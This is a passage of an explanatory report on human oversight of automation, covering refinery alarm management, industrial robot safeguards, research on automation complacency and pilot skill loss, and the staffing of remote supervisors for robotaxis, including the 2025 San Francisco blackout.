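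A gas detector had helped another crew at the refinery the previous August. Liquid overflowed from a similar drum, whose level alarm also failed, but the detector sounded. Staff shut down the unit and sprayed water to disperse the vapour.

The Texas City tower had no automatic shutdown for high level. After Milford Haven, HSE had recommended one for towers like this, as well as displays that compare the flow in with the flow out. Either would probably have prevented the accident at Texas City, but a shutdown with its own level sensor would have done so without anyone having to notice that the gauge was wrong.

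### Does better alarm management work?

EEMUA first published its alarm guide in 1999, five years after Milford Haven. Two standards followed, the American ISA-18.2 in 2009 and the international IEC 62682 in 2014. All three treat an alarm as a signal that requires an operator to act. If no response is needed, the message belongs in a log or on a display.

Staff go through the alarms one by one and write down the cause, the right response, the time available and what happens if nobody acts. They delete alarms that fail this test, rank the rest, and set the system to suppress those that are meaningless in a particular state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that is switched off. At Texas City, such a review should have revealed that crews deliberately filled past an alarm set at 72% of the gauge's range.

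EEMUA's benchmark for one operator is less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven, the rate per operator was about 13 times the upset limit, even if the two operators shared the alarms equally.

A plant can easily show that this work reduces the number of alarms, because the control system logs them. It is harder to show that operators then deal with more of the important ones, which is what matters in a LOPA. If a control failure sets off a particular alarm once in ten years, the plant would need centuries of records to tell whether the operator's PFD was 0.1 or 0.3.

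Plants could measure their operators' reliability much faster by pooling their alarms and checking what happened after each one. Where an alarm sounds before an automatic shutdown, every genuine shutdown is a case in which the operator did not fix the problem in time. If a site has 200 such alarms in a year and 40 end in a shutdown, its operators have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.2, twice the usual assumption. Engineers would have to leave out false alarms and problems that went away by themselves, but most of the data already exists. A site could run the same calculation before and after cleaning up its alarms, and use the result in its next layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

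### Robots: keeping people out of reach

Stopping a factory robot usually removes the danger, but the robot can hit somebody in a fraction of a second. This leaves almost no time for a human response, so nearly all the protection is automatic.

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding machinery. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It also moved away from the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, and even an arm that moves gently is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

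The simplest protection is a fence. Where people need to get in, an interlock stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because a person may still be inside. Someone has to reset the system from outside the fence, ideally with a clear view of the whole cell.

Without a fence, designers can use speed and separation monitoring. Scanners track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

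distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's travel while reacting and braking + allowance for sensor error

Standards commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose a robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and braking takes another 0.3 seconds. In that time the person covers 64 cm and the robot 25 cm, so the system has to start reacting when they are at least 89 cm apart, plus the allowance.

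The other approach is to permit contact but limit its force and pressure. The limits vary by body part and are based partly on tests of when people begin to feel pain. They are lower if the robot can trap someone against a surface than if the person can move away. Meeting the limits often means running the robot slowly, which is one reason factories still put fast or heavy robots behind fences.

### Why the emergency stop is only a supplement

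Most robot cells also have red emergency stop buttons. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, treats them as a complementary measure that must not replace guards or other safeguards.

Under the distance formula, if a bystander takes a full second to see the danger and hit the button, instead of the scanner's 0.1 seconds, the necessary distance grows from 89 cm to more than three metres. A bystander can react that quickly only if they are watching, understand what is about to happen and have a hand near the button. The person in danger may be unable to reach it.

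An emergency stop is still worth installing because it can prevent a second blow, limit a crushing injury or stop a machine that is behaving strangely before anyone goes near it. In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), though, a person acts as its sensor and decision-maker, and nobody can count on that person to notice the danger and press the button, even if the button and wiring work every time.

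For robots, an enabling device is a better way to involve a person. A technician who has to work inside the fence while the robot moves, for instance to teach it a new path, carries this device, which has a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it normally keeps below 25 cm a second. Both letting go and squeezing hard stop the robot, because people may do either when they panic. An emergency stop protects someone only if a person acts correctly, whereas an enabling device also stops the robot if the technician faints or drops the device.

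### Who robots kill

Robot deaths are rare, and many happen when someone goes inside the safeguards to fix a problem. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched national records of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 41 deaths over 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

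That is fewer than two deaths a year, in a country with about 5,000 fatal work injuries annually. The search would have missed any record that did not mention a robot. Layne's figures also cannot show whether robots are becoming safer, because that would require knowing how many people worked near them and for how long.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace*, found 77 robot accidents that caused 93 injuries in American severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mostly led to finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly led to leg and foot fractures. The reports leave out many states that run their own safety programmes, so the national total must be higher.

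Maintenance can bypass the normal protection, as a death in Alabama in 2016 shows. A robot stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory, and a 20-year-old worker entered the cell with colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot was only waiting for a signal, and nobody had cut off its power. It restarted and crushed her. As on the railway at Urda, the machine had stopped safely, and the danger came when people tried to restart it.

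The standard protection for this work is lockout. Everyone who enters the cell first switches off the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch, and the robot cannot restart until the last person has come out and removed theirs. Lockout takes several minutes, so workers are strongly tempted to skip it when the fault takes ten seconds to clear and the production line is stopped. Designers can remove much of that temptation by putting the sensors that fail most often where workers can reach them from outside the fence.

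## Why do people miss the failures of reliable automation?

The supervisor at Buncefield and the operator at Texas City both believed instruments that were giving false readings. Psychologists have two main explanations for lapses like these. People check a system less once it has worked for a long time, and they get little practice at doing its job themselves. Experiments support both explanations, but most tested students at desktop computers, and results with professionals are more mixed. The automation in these experiments was conventional software or a simple imitation of it.

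Better automation can reduce accidents even if it makes people worse at catching its failures. Whether it does depends on how much rarer those failures become and how good people were at catching them before.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known argument on the subject comes from a five-page paper about process plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. The argument goes roughly like this:

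1. Designers see operators as unreliable and try to automate them away. But designers make mistakes too, and the operators have to deal with the results.
2. Designers can't automate everything, so operators keep whatever tasks are left over. They also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and can set the process swinging.
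4. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people learn by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute.
5. Operators need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who takes over suddenly has no such time.
6. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running.
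7. Monitoring does not solve the problem, because people cannot watch a display closely for long when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.
8. Companies install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person. The person therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that operators of the first generation of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never have the chance to learn them.

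The last of these steps holds for a computer that calculates the most efficient fuel flow, but a person does not always have to repeat a computer's calculation to see that the result is wrong. A train driver who sees another train ahead on the same track knows enough to brake. Bainbridge allowed for this kind of check, in which the operator judges only whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

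Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, for example, the control system pumps in more liquid to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the pump reaches its limit, and by then there may be little time left to act.

The paper relies mainly on reasoning and contains few measurements of its own. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it. The argument also doesn't imply that automated plants have more accidents, because operators can become worse at intervening while needing to do so far less often.

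### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied wartime radar operators' difficulty in staying alert. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps.

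Bainbridge went too far in calling monitoring for rare failures "humanly impossible". The watchers in Mackworth's experiments missed more signals after the first half-hour but still caught most of them. Someone who notices three in four failures isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard, but can usefully back up an automatic one. Other researchers have since found a similar decline in detection in semi-automated train operation and industrial process control.

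Mackworth's watchers had no automation to rely on. To study the effect of relying on it, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand, managed fuel and had to catch any malfunctions that an automatic monitoring system missed. For some participants the system's reliability was constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

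After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The researchers attributed this to complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less when it has usually worked.

Reliability alone does not explain the result, though, because the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor and who had plenty of evidence that they needed to check it. The change in reliability every ten minutes may have kept the other group alert, or reminded them that the system's past performance did not predict how it would perform over the next few minutes. Most real automation resembles the constant condition, since a working autopilot's reliability does not noticeably drop every ten minutes.

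When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So, at least over half-hour periods, they missed failures mainly when they had other things to do. This is a problem in a cockpit or control room during an upset, when the same few people have several urgent jobs.

### Following the computer, or its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of other evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors when they follow an automated instruction that is wrong.

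*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone and reported when they passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions, while the other half had only the gauges and the map.

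There were 100 events. The aid stayed silent during six of them and gave a wrong instruction during another six. Its users knew it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always right. These are the average results per person:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
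| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of them. Nearly a quarter of the aid's users followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

But the aid also improved performance overall. With it, users gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on events where it was wrong. People should use the aid if every event matters equally, but if a crash can follow only when the aid is wrong, they would be safer without it, despite scoring lower overall. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a serious warning about cockpit design. The warning was fair, but it went well beyond what an experiment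 with students on a basic simulator could establish.

Too much trust explains the errors poorly. The aid announced 94% of events correctly, and its users followed it even though they guessed, on average, that it was right only 81% of the time. Skitka considered two possible reasons for commission errors. People may not look at the other instruments at all, or they may look but give the computer more weight. Making the gauge more prominent would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

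### Losing track of the system

A person may notice at once that automation has failed but not know what to do, because they have not been following events. Researchers describe this person as "out of the loop" and say they have lost situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, cites 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris on this problem.

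In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. When the system failed and they had to decide alone, people with poorer situation awareness took longer. How much control they had kept while the system was working made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought part of the problem was that people process information less actively when they watch a computer decide than when they decide for themselves.

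If that is right, each increase in automation should improve normal performance but make failures harder to handle. Supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much of the work was automated, then calculated the correlation between that ranking and people's performance. A correlation of 1 means that every step up in automation went with better performance, and −1 means that every step up went with worse performance.

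| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six experiments measured that performance. The result suggests that people cope better if they still make the decisions themselves, but two experiments are very little evidence.

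The method also ignores the size of an effect. If more automation slowed people by a second in one experiment and by a minute in another, both could count equally if both results were statistically significant. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for any estimate of how often people will fail.

### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students. Of the other four, one gave military volunteers a task outside their expertise. Another tested air traffic controllers and found that more automation had no significant effect on any of the measures.

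*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes a test in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant control room, while a computer did varying amounts of the work. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness went up.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve, but that would not show what happens when the system itself gives bad advice.

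The reply also criticises how the experiment measured situation awareness. Crews had to judge which readings were important in a given situation, which is different from knowing what those readings currently were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. In their own ratings, the operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

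The objection about the valve is sound, but it also limits the theory. Operators spend much of their time on plant faults while the automation works, and the nuclear experiment suggests that more automation may do no harm in those cases. The lumberjack effect concerns the rarer cases when the automation itself is wrong, and nobody has settled whether it holds for trained crews in realistic conditions.

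America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, has tried to connect the two kinds of research. It ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. This approach is sensible because novices are easier to recruit than licensed crews. But novices are of little use for studying the effects of years of automation, because they never had the skills that experienced operators might lose.

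Experience does not reliably protect people either. Mosier found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Airline crews on ordinary flights also let through nearly half of their own mistakes in using automation.

Professionals also tire when they monitor automation for long periods, as the 2025 experiments on flying alone in the cruise found, and European researchers expect the same of main-line train drivers. Research on cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but that findings overall were mixed.

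The automation in laboratory experiments also fails far too often to represent reliable systems. Skitka's aid was wrong 12 times in little more than an hour. If a system failed once in 100,000 one-hour trips, a participant would have to work full-time for about 50 years to encounter one failure. Frequent failures probably keep participants more alert than real operators, so the experiments may underestimate how often people miss a rare one. But Skitka's students had only ten minutes of full practice, and nobody would die if they missed a gauge. Those differences could make the experiments overestimate how often real operators miss failures. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

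### Is it really complacency?

Calling an operator complacent requires knowing how often they should have checked. Checking takes time from other work. If a system's failures become a hundred times rarer, each check is worth about a hundredth as much, and an operator who keeps checking as often may be neglecting something more dangerous. An operator with sensible priorities can therefore be expected to miss an occasional failure.

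The experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh partly supports this view, since people caught the failures when they had nothing else to do. Other results are harder to explain as good judgement. People with consistently poor automation had good reason to check it, yet they also did badly. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though a perfectly accurate gauge was on the same screen. They were busy with the joystick, but a glance at the gauge would often have been enough.

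Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it assumes a cause. They argue that several mechanisms can cause these errors, and that organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures that address only some of them. After an accident, a warning might change the behaviour of an operator who ignored a display out of carelessness. But if the operator was handling two other problems and the display had been right for ten years, the next operator will probably ignore it too.

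Some operators instead turn the automation off. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Monitoring was boring but carried great responsibility, and it gave the operators no chance to practise the skills they would need in an emergency.

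### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good group for studying skill loss because they learn to fly by hand, then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator in 2014. The pilots flew through routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

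The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had problems keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

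Those who did worse on such tasks had generally let their minds wander more while the automation was on. That is only a correlation, but it fits Bainbridge's point that knowledge of the current situation comes from active control. Practising turns and landings by hand may therefore not be enough, because a pilot can do both well and still fail to notice that the speed display is wrong. The crew of Air France 447 had trouble both handling the aircraft and understanding what had happened to it.

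The study tested few pilots, and at only one point in time, so it could not track skills as they faded. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The hand-flying result also seems to conflict with a larger study by Haslbeck and Hörmann. *Flying the Needles* tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew an instrument approach by hand using only basic position and flight data. Recent practice was a much better predictor of their precision than total experience, experience on that type of aircraft or time since leaving flight school.

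The two studies are compatible if hand-flying becomes less precise without becoming unsafe. A pilot who is out of practice may drift further from the ideal path than a colleague who practised last week, but still land normally. The difference would matter more in a strong crosswind or with damaged controls.

Long-haul pilots are the most likely to be out of practice, because they make only a few flights a month and a colleague may fly the one landing on each. An airline cannot assume that its most senior captains are also the best at taking over when the autopilot stops. This is a problem for proposals to let one pilot fly alone in the cruise, which are aimed at long flights. But Haslbeck and Hörmann compared different pilots, and long-haul crews differ from short-haul crews in more than practice, such as by flying larger aircraft and crossing more time zones.

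Trainers report a similar decline outside the laboratory. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes fading manual skills even among experienced instructors. It attributes this to restrictive airline policies, too much reliance on simulators and pilots' fear that hand-flying will trigger an alert in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Opinions and field observations cannot establish how much skill pilots have lost, and the training industry has an interest in finding a crisis. The point about monitoring is plausible, though, because a pilot may have to explain a slightly untidy approach flown by hand but would not have to explain leaving the autopilot on.

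### When better automation still means fewer accidents

Even a large decline in human performance may matter less than an improvement in the automation. In a hypothetical example, an automated vehicle fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and its operator misses 10% of the failures. Engineers then reduce the failures to one trip in 100,000, but the operator, who now rarely encounters one, misses 50% of them. The table shows the results over a million trips, along with two variations.

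| | Failures | Share missed | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old automation | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| New automation | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| New automation, with every failure missed | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Automation only three times better than the old | 333 | 50% | 167 |

With the new automation, operators are five times as likely to miss a failure, but accidents fall twentyfold. Accidents would fall tenfold even if operators caught no failures. Operators prevented 900 accidents per million trips under the old system and prevent only five under the new one.

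The example also helps explain why operators lose vigilance. An operator who makes 500 trips a year would have met a failure about once every two years with the old automation. With the new automation, that falls to once every 200 years, so most operators would never see a failure in their careers.

Accidents increase if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger factor than the number of failures falls, as in the last row, where the automation fails a third as often but the operator misses five times the share of failures. An operator who starts by missing 10% of failures can at worst miss all of them, a tenfold increase, so cutting failures by more than a factor of ten must reduce accidents of this kind.

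If the operator had originally missed only one failure in 1,000, however, the old system would have had one accident per million trips. With the new automation and operators missing half the failures, there would be five. A hundredfold reduction in failures would have made the system five times as dangerous. Automation is therefore most worrying in jobs where failures are common but obvious and people deal with nearly all of them, because it can destroy a very good backup.

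The twentyfold gain could also disappear if the company changed how it used the system. Running twenty times as many trips would bring the number of accidents back to where it was, though each trip would still be safer. If the company removed another safety barrier because the automation had improved, or ran vehicles faster and closer together for the same reason, accidents could become more frequent or kill more people.

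The table leaves out some of the harm that skill loss can do, because it also affects trips on which the automation openly stops and a person has to take over. Suppose this happens on one trip in 1,000, and people at first cause an accident in one of every 1,000 takeovers. That adds one accident per million trips. If lack of practice made accidents during takeovers a hundred times more likely, they would add 100 per million trips, as many as silent failures caused under the old automation. A decline that steep is unlikely, but even a much smaller one would matter on a system that often hands control back.

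An operator's real miss rate is also very hard to measure when failures are rare. A company with 100,000 trips a year would have about one failure a year with the new automation, so it would need a decade to collect ten.

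## Can one remote supervisor back up many vehicles?

Developers of automated buses, shuttles and driverless taxis want to replace the person on board each vehicle with a remote supervisor who looks after many. One supervisor can probably serve dozens of vehicles if each needs help only briefly and at a different time. The arrangement fails when a single event makes many vehicles request help at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025.

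Removing drivers could save a lot of money. The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) by the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. The IEA estimates that the world's fleet of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote staff can do three different jobs, and a lost connection matters more in some than in others.

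| Job | What the person does | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches for problems the software has missed | The vehicle can keep driving, but nobody is watching it |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path when the vehicle requests help | The software must resolve the problem alone or stop somewhere safe |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a radio link | Nobody is driving until the software takes over or brakes |

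Most American companies use remote assistance. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers a request for assistance (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says its cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over.

Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter in the same collection, staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The low limit makes sense because the video reaches the operator late. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph before the operator sees the image, and 4 metres at 30 mph.

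Stopping is less safe on a road than on a railway, where signals hold other trains back. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a vehicle may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without human help if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

Remote assistance also helps only with problems that the vehicle detects. Waymo's agents do not continuously watch its cars, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake that the software does not detect. Having each agent watch dozens of cars would be a poor remedy, because people monitor badly when little happens.

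### The staffing arithmetic

The average number of agents a fleet keeps busy is:

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses an equivalent ratio from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

Suppose a fleet has 300 vehicles, each vehicle makes two requests an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. That would keep ten agents busy on average. But ten would not be enough, because requests sometimes arrive together and agents cannot make up for the minutes they spent idle earlier.

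Now suppose a power cut makes each moving vehicle request help every ten minutes, and vehicles stand still until they get an answer. The waits below come from standard queueing formulas and are approximate.

| | Ordinary evening, 11 agents | Ordinary evening, 15 agents | Power cut, 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour from a moving vehicle | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Average wait before an agent responds | 40 seconds | 1 second | 9 minutes |
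| Vehicles standing still at any moment | 17 | 10 | 150 |

Fifteen agents can answer 15 requests a minute, which is as many as 150 moving vehicles generate, so the other 150 vehicles are stuck. There is one agent for every 20 vehicles on both the good evening and the bad one, so a company's ratio is a poor guide to how it will cope with an emergency.

The company could double its staff, shorten each request or make the vehicles need less help. It could also design the vehicles to wait somewhere safe, which would make the queue much less dangerous, though no shorter.

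### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service in the area and sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

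The city's emergency services described a more serious failure at a hearing in March 2026. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. A state law taking effect in July 2026 required companies to connect these callers to a person within 30 seconds.

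KQED also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or more. That figure probably counts some cars more than once, since Waymo had only about 3,000 nationwide. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and first responders had to move two. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

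Soon after the power cut, Smith suggested three possible causes: lost communications, cars rejecting the agents' suggestions, and a poor system for sorting requests. Lost communications were plausible because the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Waymo's later explanation suggests the problem was the queue of requests. At the hearing, its product director said the cars had coped at first but struggled as the blackout continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

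Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the software contributed, because its caution generated the requests that overwhelmed the staff. Waymo has since improved its staffing for major incidents and given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

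Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue in the next blackout. But the update won't help if an earthquake or flood confuses the cars in some other way, and it removes a human check from some crossings. The change is worthwhile if agents nearly always confirmed what the car had already decided. Waymo could show whether they did by publishing how often agents correctly answered "no".

In a different kind of mass failure, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino (2026)). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, though there were minor collisions, according to Caixin Global (2026). City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one passenger, stuck on a ring road with lorries passing on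 both sides, said he could not get through on the car's emergency system. A fleet-wide fault creates the most work for remote staff just when the systems they use to help may not be working.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The table combines their letters with findings from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

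| Company | Where remote staff work | Most they can do | Typical one-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Advise, or move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | Advise | Worst case 333 |
| Motional | Nevada | Advise | 300 to staff, 80 back |
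| Nuro | United States | Advise | 200 |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Advise | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Advise | Not disclosed |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff step in, the most important number in the staffing formula.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough data to set an upper limit on how much time agents could spend helping on each trip. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars made more than 400,000 trips a week, so agents had less than two minutes available per trip, including any time they spent idle or on other tasks. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Waymo's cars therefore do not depend on continuous human help in normal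 service, but the average does not show how much help they need on an unusually difficult night.

Other companies are aiming for similar ratios. The Chinese company Pony.ai told investors it was confident of reaching one assistant for every 30 vehicles by the end of 2025, according to a transcript of its *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

Spare staff would be cheap compared with drivers. If Waymo doubled its agents to 140, it would still have fewer than one for every 20 cars. Like firefighters, the extra agents would be idle most of the time but available in an emergency.

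Markey's office focuses on transmission delays and Waymo's use of agents abroad. Transmission delay is critical for remote driving, but for remote assistance, the wait for an available agent can matter far more. A signal takes 0.25 seconds to travel one way between the car and the Philippines, so a two-minute wait for an answer would be 480 times as long.

### When the remote answer is wrong

A fast answer can also be dangerous. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,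 and there was no crash.

Companies argue that their software rejects dangerous advice, but this protection is weakest when the software has requested help because it cannot interpret the scene. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, so this case is poor evidence against using staff abroad.

Remote agents can also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The child had minor injuries. The agent could not have prevented the collision, because Waymo does not use remote staff for real-time collision avoidance.

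### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Published estimates vary widely because they measure different kinds of work. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) calculates that one person could supervise between 18 and 66 vehicles if the only task were watching each one merge onto a motorway. The lower figure assumes that merges reach the supervisor one after another, with no gaps or delays, but real merges would overlap, especially at rush hour.

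In field trials, one person has supervised larger numbers of robots that carry no passengers. *GURU* (2026) cites research by Adams and colleagues for DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one person supervised 100 air and ground robots. The person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. The trials show that one person can run such a team, but not that they would reliably notice when a robot was about to hurt somebody. US rules for small civilian drones normally allow a person to fly only one at a time.

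How many vehicles one supervisor can back up also depends on how much attention a single vehicle may need. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tested operators with simultaneous requests from several vehicles at road works, cites Hashimoto and colleagues' question of who looks after the other vehicles when one needs an operator's full attention. A centre might need as many as one extra operator for each of those other vehicles.

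German law requires a "technical supervisor" for highly automated vehicles. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested a workstation for this job with 34 people with the required professional background. They rated it favourably, but ease of use does not show how many vehicles one person can handle. A more useful test would replay the requests from the San Francisco blackout to working agents, count their wrong answers and measure their delays.

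### Automated buses and shuttles

Many public-transport pilot projects still keep a person on board. One in the Furttal valley, near Zurich, has a safety driver behind the wheel. On 26 February 2026, another vehicle hit a test vehicle standing in a queue from behind, causing damage but no injuries, according to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*. The official record does not specify whether the automation was on. Even if it was, a driver stuck in a queue could have done little.

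A person on board can help only if they have the means to act. In November 2017, a lorry reversed slowly into an automated shuttle that had stopped in front of it in Las Vegas. To back the shuttle away, the attendant needed a hand-held controller, which was in a storage compartment. American investigators found that the attendant's inability to quickly take manual control contributed to the collision.

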